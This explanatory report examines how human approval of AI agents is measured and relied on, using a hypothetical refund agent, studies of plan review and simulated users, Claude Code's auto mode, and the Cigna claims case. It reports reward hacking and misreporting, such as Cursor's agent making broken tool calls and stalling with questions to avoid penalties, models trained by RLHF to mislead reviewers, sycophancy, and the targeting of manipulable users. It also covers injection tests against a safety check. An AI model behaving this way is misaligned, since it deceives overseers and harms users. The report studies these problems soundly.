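### Detecting sudden changes

Shukla's monitoring algorithm searches live data for unusual patterns. It first converts each measurement to a rolling z-score, which is the number of standard deviations between the measurement and its recent average. If the shop's daily override rate has averaged 4% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, a day at 7% has a z-score of 3. The algorithm then combines the z-scores into one score for each of Shukla's five axes, which include safety and human-centred interaction.

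Next, it compares each axis score with a moving average that gives more weight to recent values:

new average = λ × today's score + (1 − λ) × previous average

Shukla sets λ to 0.25. Suppose the human-centred score consists only of the override rate, and its moving average is 0. A score of 3 raises the average to 0.75, leaving a gap of 2.25 between the two. The algorithm raises an alarm if the gap exceeds a limit, set as a chosen multiple of the score's recent standard deviation. If the limit is 2, the shop gets an alarm. If the score is still 3 the next day, the gap shrinks to 1.69 and the alarm stops, although clerks are still overriding far more than they used to.

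Finally, the algorithm checks whether the axis scores form an unusual combination. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the scores are from their averages while allowing for how they usually move together. Suppose efficiency and user feedback have a correlation of 0.8. If both are two standard deviations above average, the squared distance is 4.4. If efficiency is two standard deviations above average and feedback is two below, the squared distance is 40. With two scores, a limit on the squared distance designed to give about 1% false alarms would be 9.2, so only the second combination would trigger an alarm.

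This could help the shop notice a bad update quickly, including one that makes clerks suddenly accept everything. But the algorithm only detects change, so it can't show whether the usual state is good. If the clerks had been rubber-stamping since the first day, their behaviour would count as normal. A decline in checking over many months might also go unnoticed, because the averages would decline with it.

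Shukla tested the algorithm on simulated workflows with four kinds of inserted problem. It detected goal drift, in which agents depart from their instructions, in an average of 5.6 seconds, compared with 12.3 seconds for fixed thresholds. False alarms fell from 4.5% to 0.9%. Another of the problems, called a "trust shock", was simulated negative feedback from users. The test therefore shows that the algorithm can detect a burst of negative feedback, but not whether that feedback reflects users' trust.

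Some of the results are also inconsistent. Shukla reports that the algorithm was 2.3 to 3.9 seconds faster than fixed thresholds across the problems, but the figures for goal drift and safety violations imply differences of 6.7 and 7.5 seconds. Shukla also ran the algorithm on 8,400 events from a real office assistant, in which two people had labelled the anomalies, but gives no separate results for those events.

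### Using a score to decide what an agent may do

*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, describes a design that uses AWS products and in which a score determines an agent's permissions. The score ranges from 0 to 100 and covers the agent's last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score; safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each; and efficiency for 15%.

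| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0 to 40 | Read and list information |
| Supervised | 41 to 70 | Write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71 to 90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| Autonomous | 91 to 100 | Anything, with checks only afterwards |

Every agent starts on probation. It moves up if its score stays at least five points above the bottom of the next tier for all 50 actions, and moves down as soon as its score falls below its current tier. Safety also has a separate minimum, so an agent can't make up for dangerous behaviour with good results elsewhere, but AWS doesn't say what that minimum is. A single unauthorised tool call in tests with hostile inputs blocks a new version from reaching users.

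Overrides also cap the safety score, so if operators reject 30% of the agent's proposals, its score can't exceed 70. The system also mixes planted test cases into real traffic, but these check the agent's behaviour, not whether its reviewers are paying attention.

The design is therefore vulnerable to rubber-stamping. Suppose an agent in the supervised tier averages 74 on the other four measures and would score 100 for safety if nobody rejected any of its proposals. The morning team catches fewer of the agent's faults than the evening team and rejects only 3% of its proposals, which limits its safety score to 97. If that figure enters the weighted average, the agent's overall score is 78.6, above the 76 it needs for the trusted tier, where its high-risk actions would no longer need routine approval. The evening team rejects 20%, which limits the safety score to 80 and brings the overall score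 down to 75.2, so the agent stays supervised.

Fifty actions is also a short record. An agent that does something seriously harmful once in every 200 actions has a 78% chance of completing 50 actions without doing so.

AWS reports no trial or customer results, so there is no evidence yet that the design reduces harm or that its score predicts which agents will behave well. It offers the weights and tier boundaries as a starting template and doesn't explain how it chose them. The separate safety minimum and the slow promotions are sensible precautions, but a shop using the design should also measure its clerks' catch rate before counting their approvals in the agent's favour.

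### Simulated users and judge models

User studies are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model play the user or rate the agent. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) introduces Proactivity-Gym, a test environment for agents that offer help before anyone asks. The researchers ran 23 combinations of model and agent software through scenarios lasting 7 to 10 simulated days. Two judge models rated the interactions from 1 to 5 on five aspects of trust, such as reliability and technical competence. Oh and colleagues write that the ratings are "not direct measurements of human psychological trust".

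The ratings mostly reflected how well the agent did its tasks, with a correlation of 0.70. They were much less sensitive to whether the agent took more initiative than the user wanted. Claude Opus 5 averaged 4.60 for technical competence but showed the user's preferred level of initiative in only 52.4% of tasks.

People seem to care more than the judge models about whether an agent respects its user's wishes. In a separate study, Oh and colleagues had 30 people read logs of an agent that got its tasks right but sometimes acted without the approval its user had asked for. Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when the agent stopped respecting the user's wishes, and rose by only 1.27 points when it began respecting them again. The people and the judge models rated different material, so this isn't a direct comparison. The two judge models' average scores for each combination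 correlated at 0.98, so adding a second judge would not have revealed the problem.

In Proactivity-Gym, fixed rules decide whether the simulated user approves a request, and a model only writes the reply. An approval rate from this environment would therefore mainly measure how often the agent's requests met the researchers' rules.

Better evidence comes from experiments that replace simulated users with real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had 451 people play customers of an airline or a shop in 165 tasks, and compared them with 31 simulated users. The same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, which tended to give all the details at once, stay polite and complain less. One simulated user, GPT-5.1, also gave higher ratings than people did for willingness to use the agent again,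 which is close to what this reference calls adoption.

The benchmark's automatic scoring didn't match people's judgements either. People rated 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures as successful. Some of these people may have been wrong, since the benchmark checked the final state of the database and a customer could easily miss an incorrect entry.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. Simulated users made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. They were also a poorer substitute for some groups of people, including speakers of Indian English.

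Only one of these comparisons measured reliance directly. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, used simulated users to repeat an earlier experiment in which 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. People relied on 83% to 90% of answers that began confidently, depending on the subject, and on 6% to 15% of those that began with doubt. The best simulated user's rates were off by an average of 22.5 percentage points, only slightly better than the 27.2-point error from using the overall human average for every condition.

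Wang and Hu tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters. Today's strongest models may well do better, but greater capability may not be enough. Zhou and colleagues found that, outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models weren't reliably better at imitating users. They also found that telling one model how real users behave made some of its behaviour more realistic but lowered its overall similarity to people from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

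Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. The shop could use this method to test its agent's conversations with customers. The shop has less reason to simulate its clerks, because none of these experiments compared simulated and real people reviewing an agent's proposed actions. For now, it can use simulated clerks to check that the agent asks for approval when it should and the software logs the answer, but it needs real clerks to measure a catch rate.

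## What happens when designers act on the signals?

If the shop's measurements show that its clerks miss most faulty refunds, it could change how it asks for approval, hand most of the checking to software, reduce review as the agent builds up a record, or train the agent on the clerks' answers. Developers and regulators have tried all of these. Each change also affects the signals, so figures from before and after may not be comparable.

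### Asking about the whole plan

An agent that presents a plan before it starts can ask one larger question instead of dozens of small ones. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested whether people are better at judging an agent when they can take part in its planning and its work. They gave 248 people six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill, booking flights and setting an alarm. An assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now well out of date, wrote a plan for each task and carried it out in a simulation. Three of these plans were sound and three had flaws. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

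Participants said whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome. He et al. counted this trust as calibrated if the person trusted a plan that experts had given full marks or distrusted one with a lower score. Depending on the task and the group, 75% to 97% of people had calibrated trust when the original plan was sound, but only 3% to 27% did when it was flawed. Letting people edit the plans didn't improve calibration on any task, and it worsened calibration on the alarm task.

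The groups that couldn't edit the plans make the cleanest comparison, because they all judged the same text. Averaged over the tasks, they distrusted the flawed plans and the sound plans equally often, 12.7% of the time, so they showed no sign of telling them apart.

He and colleagues suggest that the flawed plans were too plausible. They were neatly structured and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)." In a currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, but the assistant could take only one action per step, so it always left one out. When people could edit the plan, the success rate rose from zero to only 10–13%.

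Editing also spoiled some good plans. The assistant set the alarms correctly for 95% and 89% of people in the two groups that couldn't edit the plan, and for 75% and 82% in the two that could. People who helped plan or carry out the task also reported a heavier mental load. Overall success rates didn't differ significantly between the groups.

The expert ratings probably understate how well the participants judged the plans. The plan for the credit card bill had a flaw, but the assistant working alone still completed the task correctly 78% of the time, so people who trusted that plan to work were usually right. The plan for a trip to Japan was sound, but the assistant alone succeeded only 6% of the time, mostly because it chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Letting people approve or correct each action raised the success rate to 23%. A designer who asks for approval only at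 the planning stage will miss faults like this one, which appear once the work has begun.

Felder and colleagues built Waypoint to make an agent's plans easier to question. One developer they interviewed said they had become used to pressing "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes" because an agent kept asking for confirmation. Waypoint marks the assumptions behind a plan, highlights unusual decisions and lists the tests that should show whether each phase has worked. Reviewers can comment on any part of the plan or reject an assumption. Sixteen people with software experience each planned one feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex.

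| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing and revising, including the agent's revisions | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Requests and comments from all participants | 54 | 83 |
| Of these, about tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Trust in the planning tool (out of 5) | 3.25 | 3.81 |
| Willingness to let the agent carry out the plan (out of 5) | 3.38 | 3.88 |

Participants asked better questions with Waypoint and felt more ready to let the agent proceed, but they did not do significantly better on a short quiz about the code and the plan. Better plans may have justified their extra confidence, or they may have felt more confident because they spent longer on the plans. The study can't show which, because the plans contained no planted errors. Agents later carried out all 32 plans, and every result passed the tests of required behaviour, as did 16 results that agents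 produced without any plan.

Some evidence suggests that the reviewers' work had an effect. Agents followed 31 of the 33 checkable requests that reviewers had added to Waypoint plans, compared with 11 of 18 for ordinary plans. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the two sets of requests differed.

### Making people think before they approve

A more forceful design interrupts the habit of accepting the AI's suggestions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs in an experiment with 199 people. One made people decide for themselves before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only if they asked. People relied less on wrong suggestions with these designs than when they were simply shown the AI's answer and an explanation. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance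 the most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

If the same trade-off holds for refunds, the shop's clerks will prefer the review screen that lets more faulty refunds through, and a developer who chooses between screens by their questionnaire answers could pick that one.

A compulsory approval step may demand very little thought. *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes CoSLR, a system of agents that helps researchers write literature reviews. A researcher has to approve the search strategy, the choice of papers and the final report, but can pass each checkpoint with a single confirmation. After about 15 minutes with the system, 22 of 63 participants (34.9%) rated their trust in its summaries and reports "without additional human checking" as 4 or 5 out of 5. Another 19 rated it 1 or 2.

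These ratings show that the belief that checking isn't needed can be fairly common even when checkpoints are compulsory. They don't show that anyone skipped a check. Islam and colleagues point out that participants may have taken the question to mean checks beyond the compulsory ones. Nobody measured how accurate the summaries were, so the trust may have been deserved.

Islam and colleagues recommend asking for more effort where an undetected error would do the most harm, for example by making researchers open a cited source before they approve the final text. They didn't test this. The shop could similarly make clerks open the order history before they approve a large refund, while still letting them approve small ones with a click. It should then measure the catch rate again, since clerks can open a page without reading it.

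### Asking much less often

Anthropic took the opposite approach with Claude Code. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most of its individual and team plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator has set a different default. An automated check lets the agent's safe actions through and blocks the risky ones. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In October, Anthropic announced that it would make auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps too.

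The argument for the change is that the old prompts protected people much less than they appeared to. Users approved 97% of them, and paid testers stopped far fewer dangerous commands than the automated check did. Auto mode also ignores the broadest rules that users had written to avoid prompts, so it is stricter for those users than their previous setup. Within Anthropic, the check stopped an agent that was about to grant full administrative control when it had been asked to set up read-only access to billing.

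Some of the other evidence is weaker. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack agents with instructions hidden in the material they read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But such attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against recent Claude models with no check at all, so the test provides very little evidence of what the check adds. Anthropic also reports that auto mode users at business customers submit about 25% more code changes, but these users may already have been more productive, and the figure doesn't measure the quality of the changes.

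A test by the safety company Apollo Research is more informative about the check itself. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the check, it missed 7% of Apollo's attacks, down from 12%. Among attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

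The main objection is that an automated check may lack information that the user has. A developer who is bad at spotting dangerous commands may still be the only person who knows that a folder called "old" holds the sole copy of this year's accounts. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. It isn't clear how well they will do this after months of seeing hardly any prompts. They may be out of practice, or they may pay more attention because prompts are rare.

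Replacing the prompts also removes much of the data that an evaluator would use to study trust:

| Signal | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Approval rate | It covers only the few actions that still reach a person, so it can't be compared with earlier figures |
| Time spent on a decision | It is missing for nearly all actions |
| Catch rate for planted errors | It describes the automated check, unless some prompts remain |
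| Autonomy setting | Staying in auto mode says little once it is the default, but switching back to manual approval says more |
| Interruptions and reversals | They remain available, and objections that used to appear as rejections may move here |
| Answers after a block | They show whether people overrule the check when the agent asks for permission |

The shop could still collect some of the data it would otherwise lose by asking clerks to review a small random sample of actions. Suppose ten clerks review 600 proposals a day, and an automated check then handles 98% of them, leaving 12 for the clerks. If one in ten of those is a planted error, the shop will need about 83 working days to collect 100 results. Those results will measure how clerks behave when each sees about one proposal a day, and they may behave quite differently when each sees sixty.

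### Reducing review in stages

Designers can reduce human review in stages as an agent gains experience. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

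As described, these stages depend on how many patients the system has treated, not on how often doctors override it. The same is true of an earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Doctors review the first 250 patients' renewals as they happen and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, instead gives the first threshold as 250 renewals per drug class, followed by a random sample of about 10%. With several drug classes, that would mean much more review.

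Utah may also set performance standards. The state's Department of Commerce asks companies to describe their pilot's phases and "benchmark requirements" in its application form, *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*. An agreement could therefore require a company to achieve a certain result before moving to the next phase, but the published thresholds are counts rather than measures of performance.

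One advantage of a count over an override rate is that reviewers can't reach the threshold sooner by approving more of the agent's decisions. The tiers that AWS proposes for agents lack this protection, because reviewers who rarely object help the agent gain more freedom. But 100 patients is a short record. Even if none of the first 100 prescriptions were unsuitable, the true rate of unsuitable prescriptions could still be as high as 3%.

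Overrides would add less information than they seem to unless someone also measured how well the doctors review. Suppose four of the first 100 prescriptions were unsuitable and the doctors had a one-in-four chance of catching each, the same catch rate as clerk B. They would then have a 32% chance (0.75⁴) of overriding none of the four. A company could get a much better estimate by having other doctors decide a random sample of cases without seeing what the AI had prescribed.

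Agreement rates need similar care. In *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (Axios, 2026), a state spokesperson said Doctronic's data showed its AI matching doctors' recommendations in more than 99% of cases. If doctors would renew 98% of such prescriptions, a system that renewed every one would match them 98% of the time but get the important cases wrong, which are the few a doctor would refuse.

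In April 2026, Utah's medical board received a reply to a letter urging the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The reply, Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), pointed out that a licensed doctor was still reviewing every refill. How reassuring this is depends on the share of errors the doctors catch.

### Training an agent to win approval

Developers can also use people's answers to change the agent itself. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a reward for each output it tries and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that earned the most. Suppose the shop gives its agent one point for every refund proposal that a clerk accepts and nothing for a rejection. Clerks accept sound proposals, but they also accept faulty ones when they don't notice the fault. The agent earns the same point either way, so training reinforces whatever led the clerk to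 accept the proposal.

The agent can therefore raise its score by making fewer mistakes or by making its mistakes harder to see. In this example, clerks accept 98% of sound proposals:

| | Faulty proposals | Catch rate | Acceptance rate | Faulty refunds accepted per 100 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 25% | 95.7% | 7.5 |
| The agent halves its faults | 5% | 25% | 96.9% | 3.8 |
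| The agent's faults become harder to notice | 10% | 5% | 97.7% | 9.5 |

The last agent does the most harm and earns the highest reward, and it can do both without intending to deceive. Training will tend to produce confident wording if that is easier to learn than the details of the returns policy.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train models on people's judgements, to train models to answer questions about long passages and write short programs. They then had people judge the results within a few minutes. People approved more answers after the training, but the answers were no more likely to be correct. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the passages and 18.3% for the programs. Some answers about the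 passages used invented or selective evidence, and some faulty programs passed the simple tests people tried.

People with more time might have caught more of these errors. But reviewers of real agents often have less time than Wen and colleagues' participants did, and a clerk may spend only a few seconds checking a refund.

A related problem appeared in ChatGPT in April 2025. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind it, users soon complained that the model had become sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing with almost anything. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. According to its report *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the company made several changes at once,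 nobody can say how much of the problem came from the ratings.

Before OpenAI released the update, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company went ahead because its standard tests looked good and the users who tried the update in a small trial seemed to like it. A trial that measures whether users like an agent's answers is badly suited to detecting that the agent has learned to please them.

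Coding companies train on acceptance more directly. In *Improving Cursor Tab with Online RL* (2025), Cursor describes how it trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In the company's example, the model earns 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

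0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only when that chance is above 25%. Cursor reports that its new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the number of opportunities stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The model seems to have improved mainly by keeping quiet when users would have said no. Programmers probably welcome this, but it doesn't show that the suggestions became more correct.

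Agents that do longer tasks have more ways to exploit such a reward. In *Improving Composer through Real-Time RL* (2026), Cursor describes training its coding agent on users' responses. The agent learned to make broken tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because Cursor discarded those attempts instead of penalizing them. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the reward. An evaluator who saw only the extra questions might have thought the agent had become more careful.

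### Rewarding something better than approval

One remedy is to ask people to judge after they have seen what happened. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had evaluators look at simulated consequences of an AI's advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses before rating it. Models trained on these ratings served users' interests better than models trained on immediate ratings. Making advice sound good does less to raise its rating once evaluators have seen where it leads.

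The shop could copy this by rewarding the agent for refunds that nobody reverses within 30 days, but customers rarely complain about receiving too much, so the agent would learn to overpay. Training on a random sample of cases that experts have judged would be safer but more expensive.

Another remedy is to have a second model remove bad examples before training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving well with everyone else. Filtering helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Detecting the problem afterwards is also hard. Wen and colleagues tried a method that examines a model's internal activity and can identify models deliberately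 trained to mislead, but it didn't work on models that had learned to mislead through ordinary training.

OpenAI responded to the sycophancy episode by adding tests for sycophancy and agreeing to block a release over concerns about behaviour even when the metrics are good. These changes are sensible, but OpenAI published its account too early to show whether they work.

The shop can run a more specific test by comparing acceptance with the catch rate before and after training. If acceptance rises while the catch rate falls, the agent has probably learned to look right. The catch rate must stay out of the reward, or the agent will be trained on the test. Planted errors made by ordinary code that just changes an amount won't reproduce the trained agent's persuasive reasons, so the clerks could keep catching those errors while missing the agent's own. The shop should therefore also replay real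 faulty proposals that experts have found in the new agent's work, with the agent's reasons left in place and the payment blocked.

### Asking people to correct the agent

Corrections are attractive as training data because they show the developer what would have been right, whereas a rejection shows only that something was wrong. But asking for corrections may change what people think of the system, as Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan found in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020). They showed 153 people 90 images in which a supposed AI system had drawn boxes around human faces. Everyone judged whether the boxes in each image were right, but some people also had to fix the boxes and believed the system was learning from their work.

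People who corrected the system trusted it less and thought it less accurate than people who did not, although both groups saw the same number of mistakes. This happened even when the system improved from 70% to 90% accuracy during the session. Honeycutt and colleagues had expected people to trust a system more if it seemed to respond to their corrections.

The follow-up by the same researchers makes the finding less certain. The first of three experiments in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) separated the effect of making corrections from the effect of believing that the system learns from them. It reused data from two of the original groups and added two new groups, for a total of 107 people. Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference. People who fixed the boxes were more likely to think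 that the system had got worse over time, but their trust ratings were not significantly lower. The paper's abstract still says that corrections reduced trust.

The other two experiments used a system that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some participants could change which words the system treated as most important, a choice that is partly a matter of opinion. Being able to make these changes had no effect on their trust or on how accurate they thought the system was. All groups thought the system became more accurate over time, although its accuracy stayed the same. Accuracy also stayed the same in the face experiment, but people there thought it was getting worse. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that fixing an obvious mistake makes it more memorable, while adjusting a matter of judgement feels more like teaching the system one's own view.

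The amount paid for a parcel is a fact, but fair compensation for a late one is debatable, and a refund can depend on both. If the shop wants clerks to enter the correct amount whenever they reject a proposal, it should first introduce a field for this to a randomly chosen half of them. If it introduces the field to everyone at the same time as a new version of the agent, it won't know which of the two changed the clerks' trust.

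## Can a record of approvals show who is responsible for what an agent did?

Suppose the refund agent misplaces a decimal point and proposes $1,800 for a parcel that cost $180. A clerk accepts, the shop pays, and the customer says nothing. When the finance department finds the mistake weeks later, the log contains the clerk's name, the time and the word "accept". Shukla suggests that such records inform accountability. A manager could use this one to argue that the clerk approved the payment and should answer for it.

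This argument has some force. The clerk was the last person who could have stopped the payment, and stopping bad payments was part of the job. People may also read more carefully if they know that their names will stay on their decisions. But the log establishes only who clicked. To hold the clerk responsible, the manager also needs four other things to be true:

- The clerk's screen showed the information needed to notice the fault.
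- The clerk had enough time to look at it.
- The clerk had the skill to recognise the fault.
- The clerk had the authority to reject the proposal, without being punished for it.

If all four conditions were true, the approval is good evidence against the clerk. Others may share the blame, since the developer supplied an agent that misplaces decimal points and the manager let a single click release $1,800. If one condition was false, more responsibility belongs to whoever controlled it. For example, the developer probably designed the screen, while the manager decided how many proposals each clerk had to clear.

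Even when all four conditions hold, one missed fault is weak evidence of carelessness. If trained clerks with plenty of time catch only half of such faults, a careful clerk has about a 50% chance of missing the next one.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, examined several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them. She introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people wrongly hold someone responsible who had little control over what the system did. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers who work in industry, explains that a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator.

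One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A light on the control panel indicated that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve was stuck open. Anyone who judged the operators by what they did, without knowing what the panel displayed, would have blamed them too much.

A log of approvals can make this mistake easier, because it records what the human did but not the conditions they worked under. A fuller log can protect the reviewer. Suppose it shows that the clerk accepted the $1,800 refund after four seconds, that it was the 58th of 60 proposals the manager wanted cleared in the last fifteen minutes of a shift, and that the price of the parcel was on another page. The manager's argument looks much weaker once we know that the clerk had an average of 15 seconds per proposal and would have needed to leave the screen to see the fault.

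The same details could count against the clerk. Taking only four seconds is hard to defend if the price was next to the refund, only five proposals were waiting, and colleagues with the same workload spent a minute on similar cases. Still, recording the conditions makes it harder to blame reviewers for conditions that somebody else set.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

Review times became evidence against Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, the nonprofit news organisation ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"). The system compared each test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered it necessary. If the patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list, the software flagged the claim for denial,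 and a company doctor signed off on the denials in batches.

Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to deny 50.

A log containing only names and decisions would have shown a doctor's approval for each denial, which looks like compliance. The times are evidence that the doctors did not examine the claims individually, and they suggest that the doctors could not have done so. According to the documents, one doctor denied 121,000 claims in the two months. Reviewing them at one minute each would have taken about 2,000 hours, roughly six times what a full-time employee works in that period.

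The doctors had more power than Elish's term implies. They were licensed physicians, and the denial letters carried their signatures. ProPublica doesn't report what would have happened to a doctor who insisted on opening the files. But Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how quickly they had cleared these cases, so the company knew both the speed and the volume.

Cigna (2023) responded that the media had misrepresented a process for speeding up payments to doctors. In a longer reply, Cigna says that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and only matches codes, without algorithms or AI. The company adds that the checks take place after treatment, and that its medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match and have no incentive to deny them.

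It is relevant that a patient whose claim fails the check has already had the treatment, and that a simple rule can be right without anyone reading the file. But the 94% describes claims that the software paid without involving a doctor, so it doesn't show how doctors handled the rest. The reply also doesn't mention the 1.2 seconds.

The review times also don't show how many of the denials were wrong. In one case ProPublica describes, an outside reviewer judged a patient's $350 blood test medically necessary seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal, so successful appeals would reveal few of the mistakes. According to ProPublica, a congressional letter to Cigna mentioned that about 80% of certain denials were overturned, but those were denials of requests for approval before treatment, which PxDx doesn't handle.

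Several patients sued. The insurance plans at issue promised that a medical director would make the decision, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge rejected the idea that an algorithm could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also discussed a California law that reserves such denials for licensed professionals. There he cited the 1.2 seconds and wrote that the doctors allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm at that speed.

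The ruling was partly in Cigna's favour. The judge dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, though Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that he let them amend the complaint. The judge also relied on Cigna's records in finding that three of the six patients could not sue over its use of PxDx. Cigna says it sends a specific letter after every PxDx denial, and its files contained no such letter for those three. They offered no evidence to the contrary, so he found that PxDx had not processed their claims.

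At this stage of a case, a judge generally assumes that the allegations are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law. No court has yet decided whether Cigna's doctors failed to review the claims. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026 and the two sides were still questioning witnesses. The court had set the trial for November 2027.

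### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act puts its main duties on the companies that supply AI systems (providers) and the organisations that use them (deployers), not on the employee who clicks "accept". Its rules on oversight and logs apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. An online shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

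| Article | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically logs events relevant to risks and monitoring |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, interpreting its output, overriding it and stopping it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise |
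| 26 | Deployer | Give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Article 14 also requires the provider to enable reviewers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. A warning on the screen might help with awareness, but a clerk who knows about automation bias can still accept sixty proposals without reading them.

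Of the four conditions for holding a reviewer responsible, these articles fairly clearly cover three, with information in Article 14 and skill and authority in Article 26. The fourth, time, is missing unless "support" includes it. A deployer could send 60,000 cases a month to a qualified doctor who has full authority to refuse, although it would then struggle to argue that the oversight was effective.

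Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026, the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Under that timetable, none of the four articles applies yet in December 2026.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions, which include explicit consent, come with safeguards such as the right to have a human intervene. An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every decision.

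Under guidelines that European data protection regulators adopted in 2018, human involvement counts only if it is meaningful and not a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the system's output without real influence on the result doesn't count. A complete set of signed approvals wouldn't be enough to meet this test.

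The EU's Court of Justice held in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The case began when a woman whose loan application had failed asked for information about her score from SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for lenders. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the bank made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumer loans to applicants with poor scores in almost all cases.

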